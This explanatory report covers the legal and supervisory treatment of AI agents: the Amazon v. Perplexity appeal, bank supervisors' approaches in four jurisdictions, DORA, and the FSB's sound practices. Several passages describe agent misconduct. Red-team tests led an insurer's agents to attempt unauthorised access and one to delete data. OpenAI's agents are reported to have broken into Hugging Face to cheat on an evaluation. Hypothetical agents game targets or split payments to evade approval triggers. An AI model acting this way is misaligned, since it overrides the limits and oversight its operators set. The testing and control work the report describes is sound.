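The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first element of its claim, that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. On the evidence before the panel, only the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant, which did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's systems. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user was the only remaining candidate.

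Smith added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one. The panel also found only weak evidence that the Assistant would make Amazon lose customers or endanger its security. According to Perplexity, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks.

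Critics of the March decision felt vindicated. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, repeats an earlier description of the decision as a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. That criticism is harsh, given that no court had decided the issue before, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The panel acknowledged that earlier cases were an imperfect guide.

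Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against destructive agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon has not proved the accusation, but it could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant works, because the August ruling relied on Perplexity's description of it. No further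 ruling had emerged by early December.

### Whether a user's permission is enough

The ruling protects Perplexity from Amazon's hacking claims for now, but it does not establish that a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal. Because the panel found no access by Perplexity, it did not have to decide whether the access was authorised. *Power Ventures*, which held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had objected, therefore still applies when a company enters a site itself.

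This makes an agent's technical design legally important. If an agent runs in a browser on its provider's servers, those servers may contact the shop directly, which would strengthen the shop's argument that the provider gained access. Smith left open whether a different degree of control over the Assistant could change the result even for Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in telling retailers that no statute lets them bar agent traffic.

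Retailers also have options outside hacking law. The panel said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. Amazon can also block agents technically, as it did with Meta's Muse on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon also complained that Muse appeared to store customers' login details, although Meta had said at launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

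Someone who sends a personal agent to buy a fan may therefore commit no crime, but the shop may still bar the agent. If the agent uses the shop anyway, the customer may have broken its terms and could lose their account, though courts have not yet tested such terms in cases involving shopping agents.

The dispute also shows a drawback of requiring agents to identify themselves. Identification helps a shop detect fraud and trace mistakes, but it also lets a dominant shop exclude rivals' agents. An agent that hides its identity preserves the customer's choice but makes it harder for the shop to protect itself. The European Commission's guidelines mostly avoid this conflict because they concern disclosure to people, while China's app declarations do not resolve it.

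### Court rulings or a new statute

The August ruling shows how courts can adapt old law. The judges applied a 1984 statute to a product released in 2025 without needing a general definition of an agent. They also said their decision applied only to the technology described in that case, so it should not bind later courts to an outdated view of agents.

The same caution makes the ruling less useful to everyone else. It came nine months after Amazon's complaint, covered one browser, and found only that Amazon would probably lose on two claims. During those months, Perplexity was banned, then had the ban suspended and overturned. A large company can pay lawyers through such a process, but a startup with a similar agent might drop the product. Appeals courts in other regions may also read the CFAA differently, since the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind them.

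Courts develop case law only from disputes that somebody brings to them. Amazon had the money and motive to sue, but a customer whose agent overpays by $30 has neither. Public enforcers can act for many such customers, though they too have to work out how older consumer law applies.

Legislation doesn't guarantee certainty either. Companies spent two years planning how to comply with Colorado's first AI law, but its duties never took effect. State laws can also differ, as the thresholds in California and Colorado do, and a recruiter operating in 20 states could face several more variations. A single federal law would remove those differences, but Congress has been slow to pass any rules and might be just as slow to update detailed ones written for today's agents.

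The most durable American laws on agents each settle a narrow question. UETA has let software form contracts for more than 25 years, and AB 316 removes one defence but leaves courts to judge whether a company was careful. Congress or the states could pass a similarly narrow law on the conflict between Amazon and its customers' agents, setting out when a shop may refuse an agent that identifies itself honestly. Courts are poorly placed to decide this because it requires choosing between a shop's control of its site and competition for its customers. States could act without waiting for Congress. They adopted UETA one by one from a common text, most of them within about five years.

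## How bank supervisors outside the UK treat agents

A bank deals with its supervisor continually, while a home-repair company may never hear from a regulator. Supervisors read a bank's internal reports, send examiners into its offices, and can restrict its business or make it hold more capital. They can often press a bank to change how it runs an agent without proving it broke a specific rule. Their non-binding papers therefore carry more weight than similar advice to a shop.

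Bank supervisors also had a method for controlling decision-making software, called model risk management, long before agents existed. Much of the disagreement between them is about how far it can be extended to agents.

### Inventory, validation and monitoring

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and calculate how much capital they need. Model risk is the danger of losing money or harming customers because a model is wrong or staff use it for something it was not built to do. US regulators set out the best-known method for managing this risk in 2011, and banks in many other countries adopted similar methods.

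The bank first records each model's purpose, owner and known limits in an inventory. People who did not build the model then validate it by checking its theory, data and results. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it by comparing its predictions with what happens.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 200 of 5,000 boiler loans (4%) will default, and 290 do. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 14 either way. A gap of 90 therefore means the model is wrong or the economy has changed. The lender can then adjust the model or stop using it.

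Suppose the lender gives the whole job to an agent. It reads the application, asks for missing payslips, queries a credit agency, runs the scoring model, applies the lender's rules and emails the decision. The 2011 guidance defined a model as something that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". That covers a probability of default but not an email refusing a loan. The lender could validate the scoring model properly and still miss that the agent had been feeding it the wrong income.

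Validation is harder too, because the agent chooses its own steps. With eight tools and six steps, there are 8⁶, or 262,144, possible sequences, and 1,000 test runs would cover less than 0.4% of them. The real gap is smaller, because most of those sequences make no sense and would never occur. But the validator can't be sure which ones the agent will choose, and the agent may handle the same application differently on another day.

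Even listing agents in a bank's inventory is awkward. One general-purpose AI model might run 40 of the bank's agents, each with its own instructions and tools. If the bank lists only the model, the inventory omits most of what can go wrong. If it lists every agent, it might have to validate all 40 again when the supplier updates the model.

Independent checking and good records are still useful for agents, but a bank also needs controls that model risk management doesn't include, such as payment limits, restricted logins and a way to stop the agent halfway through a task. Banks already apply many of these controls to their employees.

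### Hong Kong's discussion paper

On 2 November 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, published its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* to seek the industry's views on how the HKMA should oversee banks' agents. The same day it launched Project SAGE, a study of how agents might shop, pay and manage company cash, and of how a firm could verify an agent's identity and authority, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). Cheng's *Know your agent* (2026) describes the project as a response to the governance and security risks of agents that conduct financial transactions.

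The HKMA's discussion paper contains preliminary views and creates no obligations, so it does not yet require a bank to have a person approve anything. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026), a published response to the paper, the HKMA proposes that banks tell customers about agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and make agents' actions traceable. In October the HKMA had also raised the idea of a registry of material agents, without requiring one.

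Some of this extends an earlier HKMA notice on generative AI, which was also not binding. In it, the HKMA urged banks to let customers opt out and held boards and senior managers accountable for decisions the technology drives, as Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

Officials have been much firmer about who takes the blame. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the regulator will never accept a bank blaming a machine for problems with its internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). The financial secretary, Paul Chan, told a conference in November that agents can carry out tasks but regulatory responsibility stays with the institution, Now TV reported. A Hong Kong bank therefore already has to answer for its agents under the ordinary rules on internal controls.

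The HKMA is also encouraging banks to use the technology. 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, reports that more than 60% of the uses tested in the second round of its generative AI sandbox, where banks try out systems under supervision, explored agents. Alongside those results, the HKMA announced a framework called ART, for accountability, resilience and trust. The sandbox's next round also admits other kinds of financial firm. Julia Leung, who heads the securities regulator, said in a Hong Kong Government release that greater autonomy should rest on "sound governance and clear accountability".

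Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the November paper, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. For example, if a small bank has three validators and 40 agents, and each validation takes one person six weeks, the first round needs 240 weeks of work. With each validator working 46 weeks a year, that would take about 21 months, and suppliers would probably have replaced several of the underlying models by then.

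Shared tools could reduce that burden. The HKMA is working with the UK's FCA, the Saudi central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on a toolkit for judging whether a particular use of AI is reliable. It hopes to release the toolkit early in 2027, according to Hong Kong China News Agency. A small bank could use the toolkit's tests instead of inventing its own, though it would still have to run them on its own agents.

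### A refusal that validation would pass

Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, wrote the Contestability response, which raises a problem that better testing cannot solve. In Thornhill's invented example, Mei Lau applies for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. Lau earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular contract. The bank's agent refuses the application, and no employee approves the refusal.

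In one version, the agent has mistaken the contract payments for transfers between Lau's own accounts. The refusal notice lists the excluded payments, so Lau can explain them. A reviewer then corrects the mistake using ordinary bank records, without anyone needing to understand how the AI model works.

In the other version, the agent has correctly applied a rule that excludes contracts a client can end at less than 90 days' notice. Lau accepts the facts but asks why such income should count as zero. The reviewer has the rule but no record of the reason for it, so the objection remains unresolved. Validators would find nothing wrong with this agent, because it followed the bank's policy.

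Thornhill wants banks to identify who can explain a disputed rule and who can change it. The proposal is untested. People had trouble challenging bank policies long before banks used agents, but agents could make this worse. An employee who hears the same complaint every week may tell a manager, while an agent will keep applying the rule unless someone has designed a way for complaints to reach the people who wrote it.

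### Singapore's guidelines for every kind of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, is further along. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, and the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later. The Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, explicitly including agents, so a bank in Singapore can tell whether the supervisor's expectations apply to its lending agent without first deciding whether the agent is a "model".

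MAS had consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists the draft's main subjects as oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the skills and capacity a firm needs. Fintech News Singapore reported that the draft made boards and senior managers responsible for putting the AI risk management framework in place.

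Under the draft, a bank would identify where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date inventory and score each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. The inventory is borrowed from model risk management, but it could also include AI that doesn't produce estimates. The lending agent would score high on all three measures. An agent that summarises meetings would probably score low on impact, so the bank could apply lighter controls to it.

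Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, describes this approach as proportionate, and MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, calls it principles-based. This flexibility means each bank has to work out which actions need a person's approval, so two banks could set different approval triggers for the same loan and each believe it had followed the Guidelines.

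A financial institution that ignores guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) commits no offence and faces no fine, but MAS may take this into account when it assesses the institution's risk. Banks therefore have more reason to follow the guidelines than most companies have to follow the Infocomm Media Development Authority's framework for agents, which no supervisor enforces.

The industry has produced more practical material, with MAS's involvement. In March 2026 MAS released a toolkit with case studies from banks, insurers and capital market firms, and four days later the banks' association published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. In July MAS, together with financial institutions and technology companies, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at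 Runtime*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as a proposed framework that would let agents carry out financial tasks safely and reliably. "Runtime" means while the agent is working and choosing the steps that a validator could not predict. These documents may shape banks' systems more than the Guidelines do, because engineers can build from them.

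### An exclusion in the United States

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It therefore still covers a lender's scoring model but not an agent that runs the model.

Despite the exclusion, regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and separate guidance from 2023 covers outside suppliers. Lending law also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If an agent rejects an application because it misread a payslip, the lender must be able to reconstruct what happened well enough to give the true reason. In practice this requires good logs, whether or not the agent counts as a model. No general federal banking rule requires a person to approve the refusal.

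Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. She was also working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation in banking, according to *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* (Campbell, 2026). A good argument for lighter regulation is that putting a tool that summarises meetings through the same process as a credit model wastes validators' time, which is hardest on a small bank with only three validators.

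Lighter treatment of low-risk agents works only if the bank reassesses an agent whenever it gains a tool or a permission, because the change can raise its risk. For instance, someone might let an agent send the customer emails it used only to draft. The US guidance that might have covered this excludes agents.

Examiners will still ask about agents. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October, US and European banking regulators were looking closely at banks' agents, their cyber defences and their ability to recover from serious disruption. Without published guidance, a US bank may learn what its examiners expect only when they arrive. Large banks can cope with this better than small ones because they talk to examiners constantly.

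### European rules on credit and technology

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines for the whole EU. Their main requirements for a bank that uses agents come from rules on lending, capital and technology, most of which apply whatever software the bank uses. In November 2025 the EBA compared EU banking law with the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines.

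The EBA's 2020 guidelines on lending already cover automated credit decisions. A bank should understand the method, data and limits of the models it uses, be able to trace how they reached a result, and have procedures for overriding them and for passing difficult cases to staff. The guidelines are not binding law, but banks must make every effort to comply with them. The guidelines do not require a person to approve every loan, though a refused applicant can rely on the GDPR's right to human intervention.

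The ECB is strictest about the models that large banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. A bank needs the supervisor's permission before using such a model and again before changing it materially. In 2025 the ECB added machine learning to its guide on these models. The permission requirement affects few agents, but one that rewrote part of a capital model could create a change that the bank was not yet allowed to use.

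The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) affects far more agents. It has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and control their outside suppliers. DORA is binding in every member state, and it makes a bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk.

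DORA also contains something close to an approval trigger. A bank must record, test, assess and approve changes to its technology before it introduces them. A coding agent can write a fix, but it should not be able to put that fix into the payment system outside the approved process. DORA has no comparable rule for decisions about customers, so it wouldn't stop an agent from refusing 500 loans without approval.

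DORA's incident rules have a similar limit. They cover events that compromise the security of a bank's systems and damage its data or services. The bank may have to report a major incident if an attacker takes over the lending agent. But if the agent misreads payslips while every system works normally, the bank may have a serious problem with its customers and nothing to report under DORA.

### How DORA reaches AI suppliers

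Suppose a German bank rents its lending agent from a software firm. The agent runs on an American company's AI model, which runs in another company's data centres. DORA covers digital services supplied on an ongoing basis, so it covers the rented agent. The bank must list the contract in a register for its supervisor and remains fully responsible for complying with financial law.

The contract must state, among other things, where the supplier processes data, what service it promises and when the bank can end the contract. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a workable plan for switching to another. The bank must consider the risks of long chains of subcontractors, which for an agent include the model's developer and the data centre company.

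An exit plan for an agent is harder to write than one for storage. A bank can copy its files to another data centre and check that they are identical. If it moves an agent to a different AI model, the same instructions may produce different decisions, so the bank would have to test the agent again before relying on it. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers may have no ongoing service for a contract to cover, but DORA's duties would still apply to the bank's own systems.

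DORA also gives European authorities direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system, much as the UK can supervise "critical third parties". The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models.

The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day. The penalty applies only to this refusal, so a supplier would not owe it merely because its agent made bad lending decisions. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service.

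Other supervisors mostly oversee suppliers through the banks. In *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond*, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) says it plans to issue guidance on outside suppliers, based on principles from the Basel Committee, the main international body for bank supervision. A 1962 law lets US regulators examine some companies that perform services for banks, but the US has no close equivalent to the EU's public list of critical suppliers.

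### Permitted actions and intended results

In November, the Dubai Financial Services Authority, the regulator for Dubai's financial centre, published *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how AI changes cyber risk, written with a research initiative called Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation. The paper is explicitly not guidance and does not create or signal any requirements. It is still useful because it deals directly with an agent's authority to act, which is the part of an agent that model risk management handles worst.

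The paper distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. A bank's payments agent may be able to write any payment instruction and have access to the account the bank pays suppliers from, but the bank intends it to pay each approved invoice once. If the agent pays an invoice twice, both payments may pass every permission check. In a foreword, Bryan Zhang, who co-created the Cambridge initiative, asks whether a firm controls "intended outcomes" as well as permitted actions. A control on outcomes would compare the total paid with the total owed.

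The Dubai Financial Services Authority groups the controls on agents' authority into five connected areas, and considers what people should do and how a firm can prove that its controls work. It also covers recovery. A bank that switches off its payments agent halfway through a batch has to find out which payments went through, finish the rest and correct any errors. The regulator calls the goal "trusted recovery", meaning that the bank can rely on its identities, data and transaction records again. Restarting the service is not enough, because an agent that restarts from a wrong record could pay everyone a second time.

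The paper also notes that a bank's own register of suppliers may not reveal that they depend on the same provider. A bank might buy agents from four firms and think it has spread its risk, when all four rely on the same AI model or data centres. Several banks could be in the same position without knowing it. The EU's authorities can look for such overlaps by comparing banks' registers, provided the registers trace subcontractors accurately.

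### Differences of substance and of style

| Supervisor | Main documents and their status | What a bank must be able to show | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Discussion paper with no new duties; existing rules on internal controls | That it controls its agents and accepts responsibility for them | No new rule; the HKMA proposes human oversight and review |
| Singapore | Guidelines that MAS uses in supervision; the first parts take effect in October 2027 | Board oversight, risk management systems and controls suited to the risk | The bank decides according to risk |
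| United States | Model risk guidance that excludes agents; general banking and lending law | Safe operation, control of suppliers and true reasons for refusing credit | No general rule |
| European Union | DORA, which is binding; EBA guidelines; ECB permission for capital models | Control of its technology and suppliers, and traceable credit decisions | Technology changes need approval; no general rule for each loan |

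The largest substantive difference concerns suppliers. European authorities can question a designated cloud company directly, while a small bank in Hong Kong has to negotiate for answers about a system it did not build. The rules also differ in scope, because Singapore's Guidelines cover agents and the US guidance on models does not. A bank with branches in both countries will therefore need an inventory of agents for Singapore's supervisor, but not under the US model guidance.

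Bowman's lighter touch and Singapore's proportionality would both let a bank spend less effort on the meeting summariser than on the lending agent, although Singapore expects the bank to assess the summariser before doing so. The HKMA's ART label changes little for a bank whose board is already accountable for its systems.

None of the four supervisors gives banks a general list of actions that an agent may take only after a person approves them. An engineer building one lending agent for all four markets could reuse most of its logs and access limits, but the bank's own risk managers would have to decide which actions need approval. Examiners will then judge those decisions case by case, and because they usually keep their findings confidential, other banks may learn little from them.

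## The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

Hong Kong, Singapore, the United States and the EU supervise banks' agents differently, but authorities from all four sit on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries. On 15 October 2026 the FSB published its final advice on how financial firms should adopt AI. It applies to insurers, fund managers and payment companies as well as banks, and some of the main changes since the June draft concern agents.

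### Who sits on the Board and why its advice spreads

The G20 group of large economies set up the FSB in 2009, after the global financial crisis. Its members are 71 financial authorities and central banks from 25 jurisdictions, according to 葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*. The jurisdictions include China and the UK. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB, which reports to the G20. He wrote *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) ahead of the G20's October meeting in Bangkok.

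The FSB cannot make law. Its consultation draft of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that FSB decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". Its influence comes from its members, who can change the rules in their own jurisdictions. In 2015, for example, the FSB agreed how much capital and debt the world's largest banks should hold to absorb losses if they failed. The Federal Reserve adopted a US rule based on that agreement in 2016, and the EU passed its own legislation in 2019.

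That precedent applies only partly to AI because, unlike the 2015 agreement, the AI practices are not a formal international standard. FSB members commit to following such standards and let the FSB monitor whether they do.

Bank supervisors wrote the practices. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the work, and Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chaired the committee that oversaw it. They worked to an accelerated timetable to keep pace with rapid advances in AI, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026), and planned the final report as a contribution to the US presidency of the G20. The text had to be flexible to suit both Bowman, who has argued for lighter regulation of low-risk AI, and MAS, which expects banks to assess every use.

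### The 12 practices

The FSB sorts the practices into organisation-wide governance, the life cycle of an AI system, and cyber and supplier risk. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the same 12 subjects in the final text. The examples in the table apply the practices to the agent that decides on boiler loans.

| Group | Practice | What it could mean for the lender's agent |
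|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may refuse loans at all |
| Governance | 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for the agent |
| Governance | 3. AI risk management | The lender records the agent, its tools and its permissions |
| Governance | 4. Organisational adaptability | The lender revises its controls after failures and near misses |
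| Life cycle | 5. Materiality and risk assessment | A new power, such as paying out loans, leads to a new assessment |
| Life cycle | 6. Selection | The lender uses simpler software where it works as well |
| Life cycle | 7. Data governance | The agent works from complete and current income records |
| Life cycle | 8. Explainability and transparency | Staff can find out why the agent refused an applicant |
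| Life cycle | 9. Performance management | Staff test the agent on past applications, then track its errors |
| Life cycle | 10. Human oversight | An employee approves the riskiest decisions |
| Cyber and suppliers | 11. Cyber and technology risk | Testers hide malicious instructions in an uploaded payslip |
| Cyber and suppliers | 12. Third-party risk | The lender has a plan in case its supplier withdraws the model |

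How much a firm has to do depends mostly on the fifth practice. The other practices become more demanding as risk and materiality increase, where materiality is roughly how much it would matter if a particular use of AI went wrong. A small credit union with an agent that summarises meetings could apply only the relevant practices, or adapt them. A large bank whose agents run a critical function should do more. The FSB also warns that not adopting AI has risks, since a bank without it may be worse at detecting fraud.

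The eighth practice asks firms to choose more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or to consider "compensating controls", such as a lower loan limit or an extra check by a person. Agents make explanation harder. A log might show that the lender's agent opened a payslip, queried a credit agency and refused the loan, without showing why the income seemed too low. In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, wanted regulators and firms to decide together whether such logs should count as an explanation (GFMA, 2026). A list of steps is often not enough for a refused applicant, who needs to know which fact to dispute.

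One of the FSB's case studies on cyber risk involves a large life insurer. DIGIT reports that testers manipulated the company's agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered this before any customer was harmed, which is a good argument for testing. But the tests covered only the attacks the testers thought of, so the insurer would still need to restrict what its agents could reach.

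The final text recommends this kind of restriction under the name "least agency". As 葉 describes it, a firm should give an agent only the permissions and access it needs for its assigned task. The idea extends "least privilege", an old rule in computer security that limits which files and systems a user can open. Singapore's framework for agents contains much the same advice. Like Singapore, the FSB wants every agent to have a unique identifier, so that a bank's records distinguish the agent's actions from employees' actions. Without one, an agent that works through an employee's login could approve a loan in that employee's name.

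### What changed between June and October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of the responses to the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, according to The Express Tribune.

| Subject | Draft of 10 June | Final text of 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Suited to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use | More intensive oversight where the risk is higher |
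| Approval by a person | Agents pose distinct challenges for oversight | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for approval |
| Comparison with staff | Firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees" | Firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |
| Other guidance | 12 practices with case studies | The same 12 subjects, with more on documentation, transparency and suppliers |
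| Legal status | Not binding | Not binding |

The advice about "synthetic employees" had some appeal, because an agent needs something like the login, spending limit and manager that a bank gives a new employee. GFMA accepted that some controls on agents may resemble those on employees, but it objected to the label. It wanted firms to focus on what they need for accountability, traceability and oversight.

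The FSB warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Express Tribune. An employee told to reduce the number of overdue loans would probably phone customers, but an agent might move every repayment date back by a month, which would meet the target without getting any loans repaid. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may not think to forbid such shortcuts, because most junior colleagues would know not to take them.

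The UK's Competition and Markets Authority still compares an agent to an employee, but only to explain that a business is responsible for both. That does not conflict with the FSB's wording, because a bank can be equally liable for mistakes by a clerk and an agent and still need different methods to prevent them.

### Approval triggers and the four kinds of oversight

The FSB's call for approval triggers has the backing of financial authorities in 25 jurisdictions. But firms choose their own triggers, so the recommendation does not specify which of the lender's loans or payments a person must approve.

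Payment size is the obvious first criterion for requiring human approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day to boiler installers, of which 400 exceed £2,000 and 50 exceed £5,000. If each approval takes six minutes, requiring approval above £5,000 creates five hours of work a day, which one employee can manage. Lowering the threshold to £2,000 would create 40 hours of work a day for five full-time employees, who might soon approve payments without reading them.

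A trigger based only on payment size would also miss some of the worst cases. A payment of £900 to an installer whose bank details changed yesterday may be more dangerous than £6,000 to one the lender has paid for years. The agent might also split a £6,000 payment into two of £3,000 to avoid the one-day wait for approval, because its goal is to pay installers promptly. The lender could apply the trigger to the total paid to each installer over a week, and require approval for any change of bank details. It would also need to enforce the triggers in software that the agent cannot alter.

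葉 reports that the final text distinguishes four kinds of oversight. The names are common ones, though people define them in slightly different ways.

| Kind of oversight | Usual meaning | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the loop | A person does the work with help from AI | An employee decides on the loan after the AI points out a missing payslip |
| Human in the loop | A person approves an action before it happens | The agent recommends a refusal and an employee confirms it |
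| Human on the loop | The system acts while a person monitors it and can step in | The agent pays installers while an employee watches for unusual payments |
| Human in command | People decide whether and how to use the system at all | Managers stop the agent from handling applications by people in debt |

One agent may need several of these at once. An approval trigger moves a single action from "on the loop" to "in the loop", so the lender can let most payments go through and hold only the risky ones for approval.

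Some systems work too fast for people to approve individual decisions. In one of the FSB's case studies, as 葉 recounts it, a large multinational bank uses agentic AI to monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day, or over 900 a second. The system is behind 75% of the bank's rules for preventing credit card fraud. A person can still review each new rule before the bank applies it to millions of transactions, and GFMA mentions such reviews among the examples in the draft. A rule that wrongly blocks one customer may block thousands, so reviewing rules is a better use of an expert's time than checking individual payments.

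The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the agents reduced the losses, because fraud also rises and falls for other reasons, and firms are more likely to offer successes than failures as case studies.

Like Singapore's framework, the final text warns that employees who rely too heavily on AI may lose their skills. A trigger that sends a loan application to an employee achieves little if that employee can no longer assess it.

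### More than 120 responses

The FSB gave the public six weeks to comment on the draft, until 22 July, and asked seven questions. One was whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer kinds such as agents. The FSB published more than 120 responses from banks such as JPMorgan Chase and UBS, the card networks Visa and Mastercard, trade bodies, small AI companies, individuals and a few public authorities. The authorities included the Bank of Russia and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote Singapore's framework for agents.

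Finance Watch and Better Markets, which campaign for stronger financial regulation, also replied, but industry respondents greatly outnumbered such groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not listed as respondents, although trade bodies may have represented some of them. Their absence matters because much of what banks told the FSB concerned information that only such suppliers have.

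GFMA generally supported the 12 practices. It mainly asked that they remain principles-based and that supervisors not turn them into prescriptive requirements. It worried especially about the case studies. If the FSB describes one bank's inventory of AI systems, an examiner elsewhere might expect every bank to build the same one. GFMA also argued that many methods of controlling agents are still too new for regulators to settle on particular ones.

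GFMA did not want the FSB to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It said that for low-risk internal tools, automatic alerts and independent tests could be as effective as manual review and easier to sustain. It also said regulators should judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than by whether a review step formally exists. That standard could be stricter than a formal check, because a bank whose employees click through an approval screen in two seconds has a review step but would fail GFMA's test.

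GFMA thought the draft said too little about one area, what happens after an agent is launched. An agent's effective abilities can change while it is in use, so approving it once, before deployment, is not enough. The association wanted the final report to cover continuous monitoring and records that let an auditor follow an agent through a multi-step task.

GFMA's most specific complaints were about suppliers. Most large language models that banks use come from a few companies that do not reveal their training data or testing methods, so a bank cannot check them as it would check its own credit model. Banks may also lack the bargaining power to demand better contract terms, and replacing one AI system with another can be difficult. GFMA therefore wanted regulators to treat dependence on a few suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system, rather than leave each bank to manage it alone.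 The request is reasonable because a bank can limit its own use of a supplier but cannot stop its competitors from depending on the same one. It would be less reasonable for a bank to use the request as an excuse not to test what it buys.

GFMA sent its letter on 21 July, the day OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the association had little chance to consider whether the incident called for firmer rules.

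GFMA complained that regulators already disagree on matters as basic as definitions, which raises costs for banks that operate in several countries. But it also asked for flexible principles and wanted each firm to decide which uses of AI are material. Supervisors can interpret flexible principles differently, so such principles tend to preserve the fragmentation GFMA dislikes. A rule requiring a person's approval before a bank's agent changes a payee's bank details would be easier to apply consistently across countries, though it might suit some banks badly.

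The FSB kept the practices voluntary, as the industry wanted, and dropped the "synthetic employees" label. It also made its advice on overseeing high-risk agents more demanding, which suggests it did not simply follow the banks' trade bodies.

### A menu that may become a baseline

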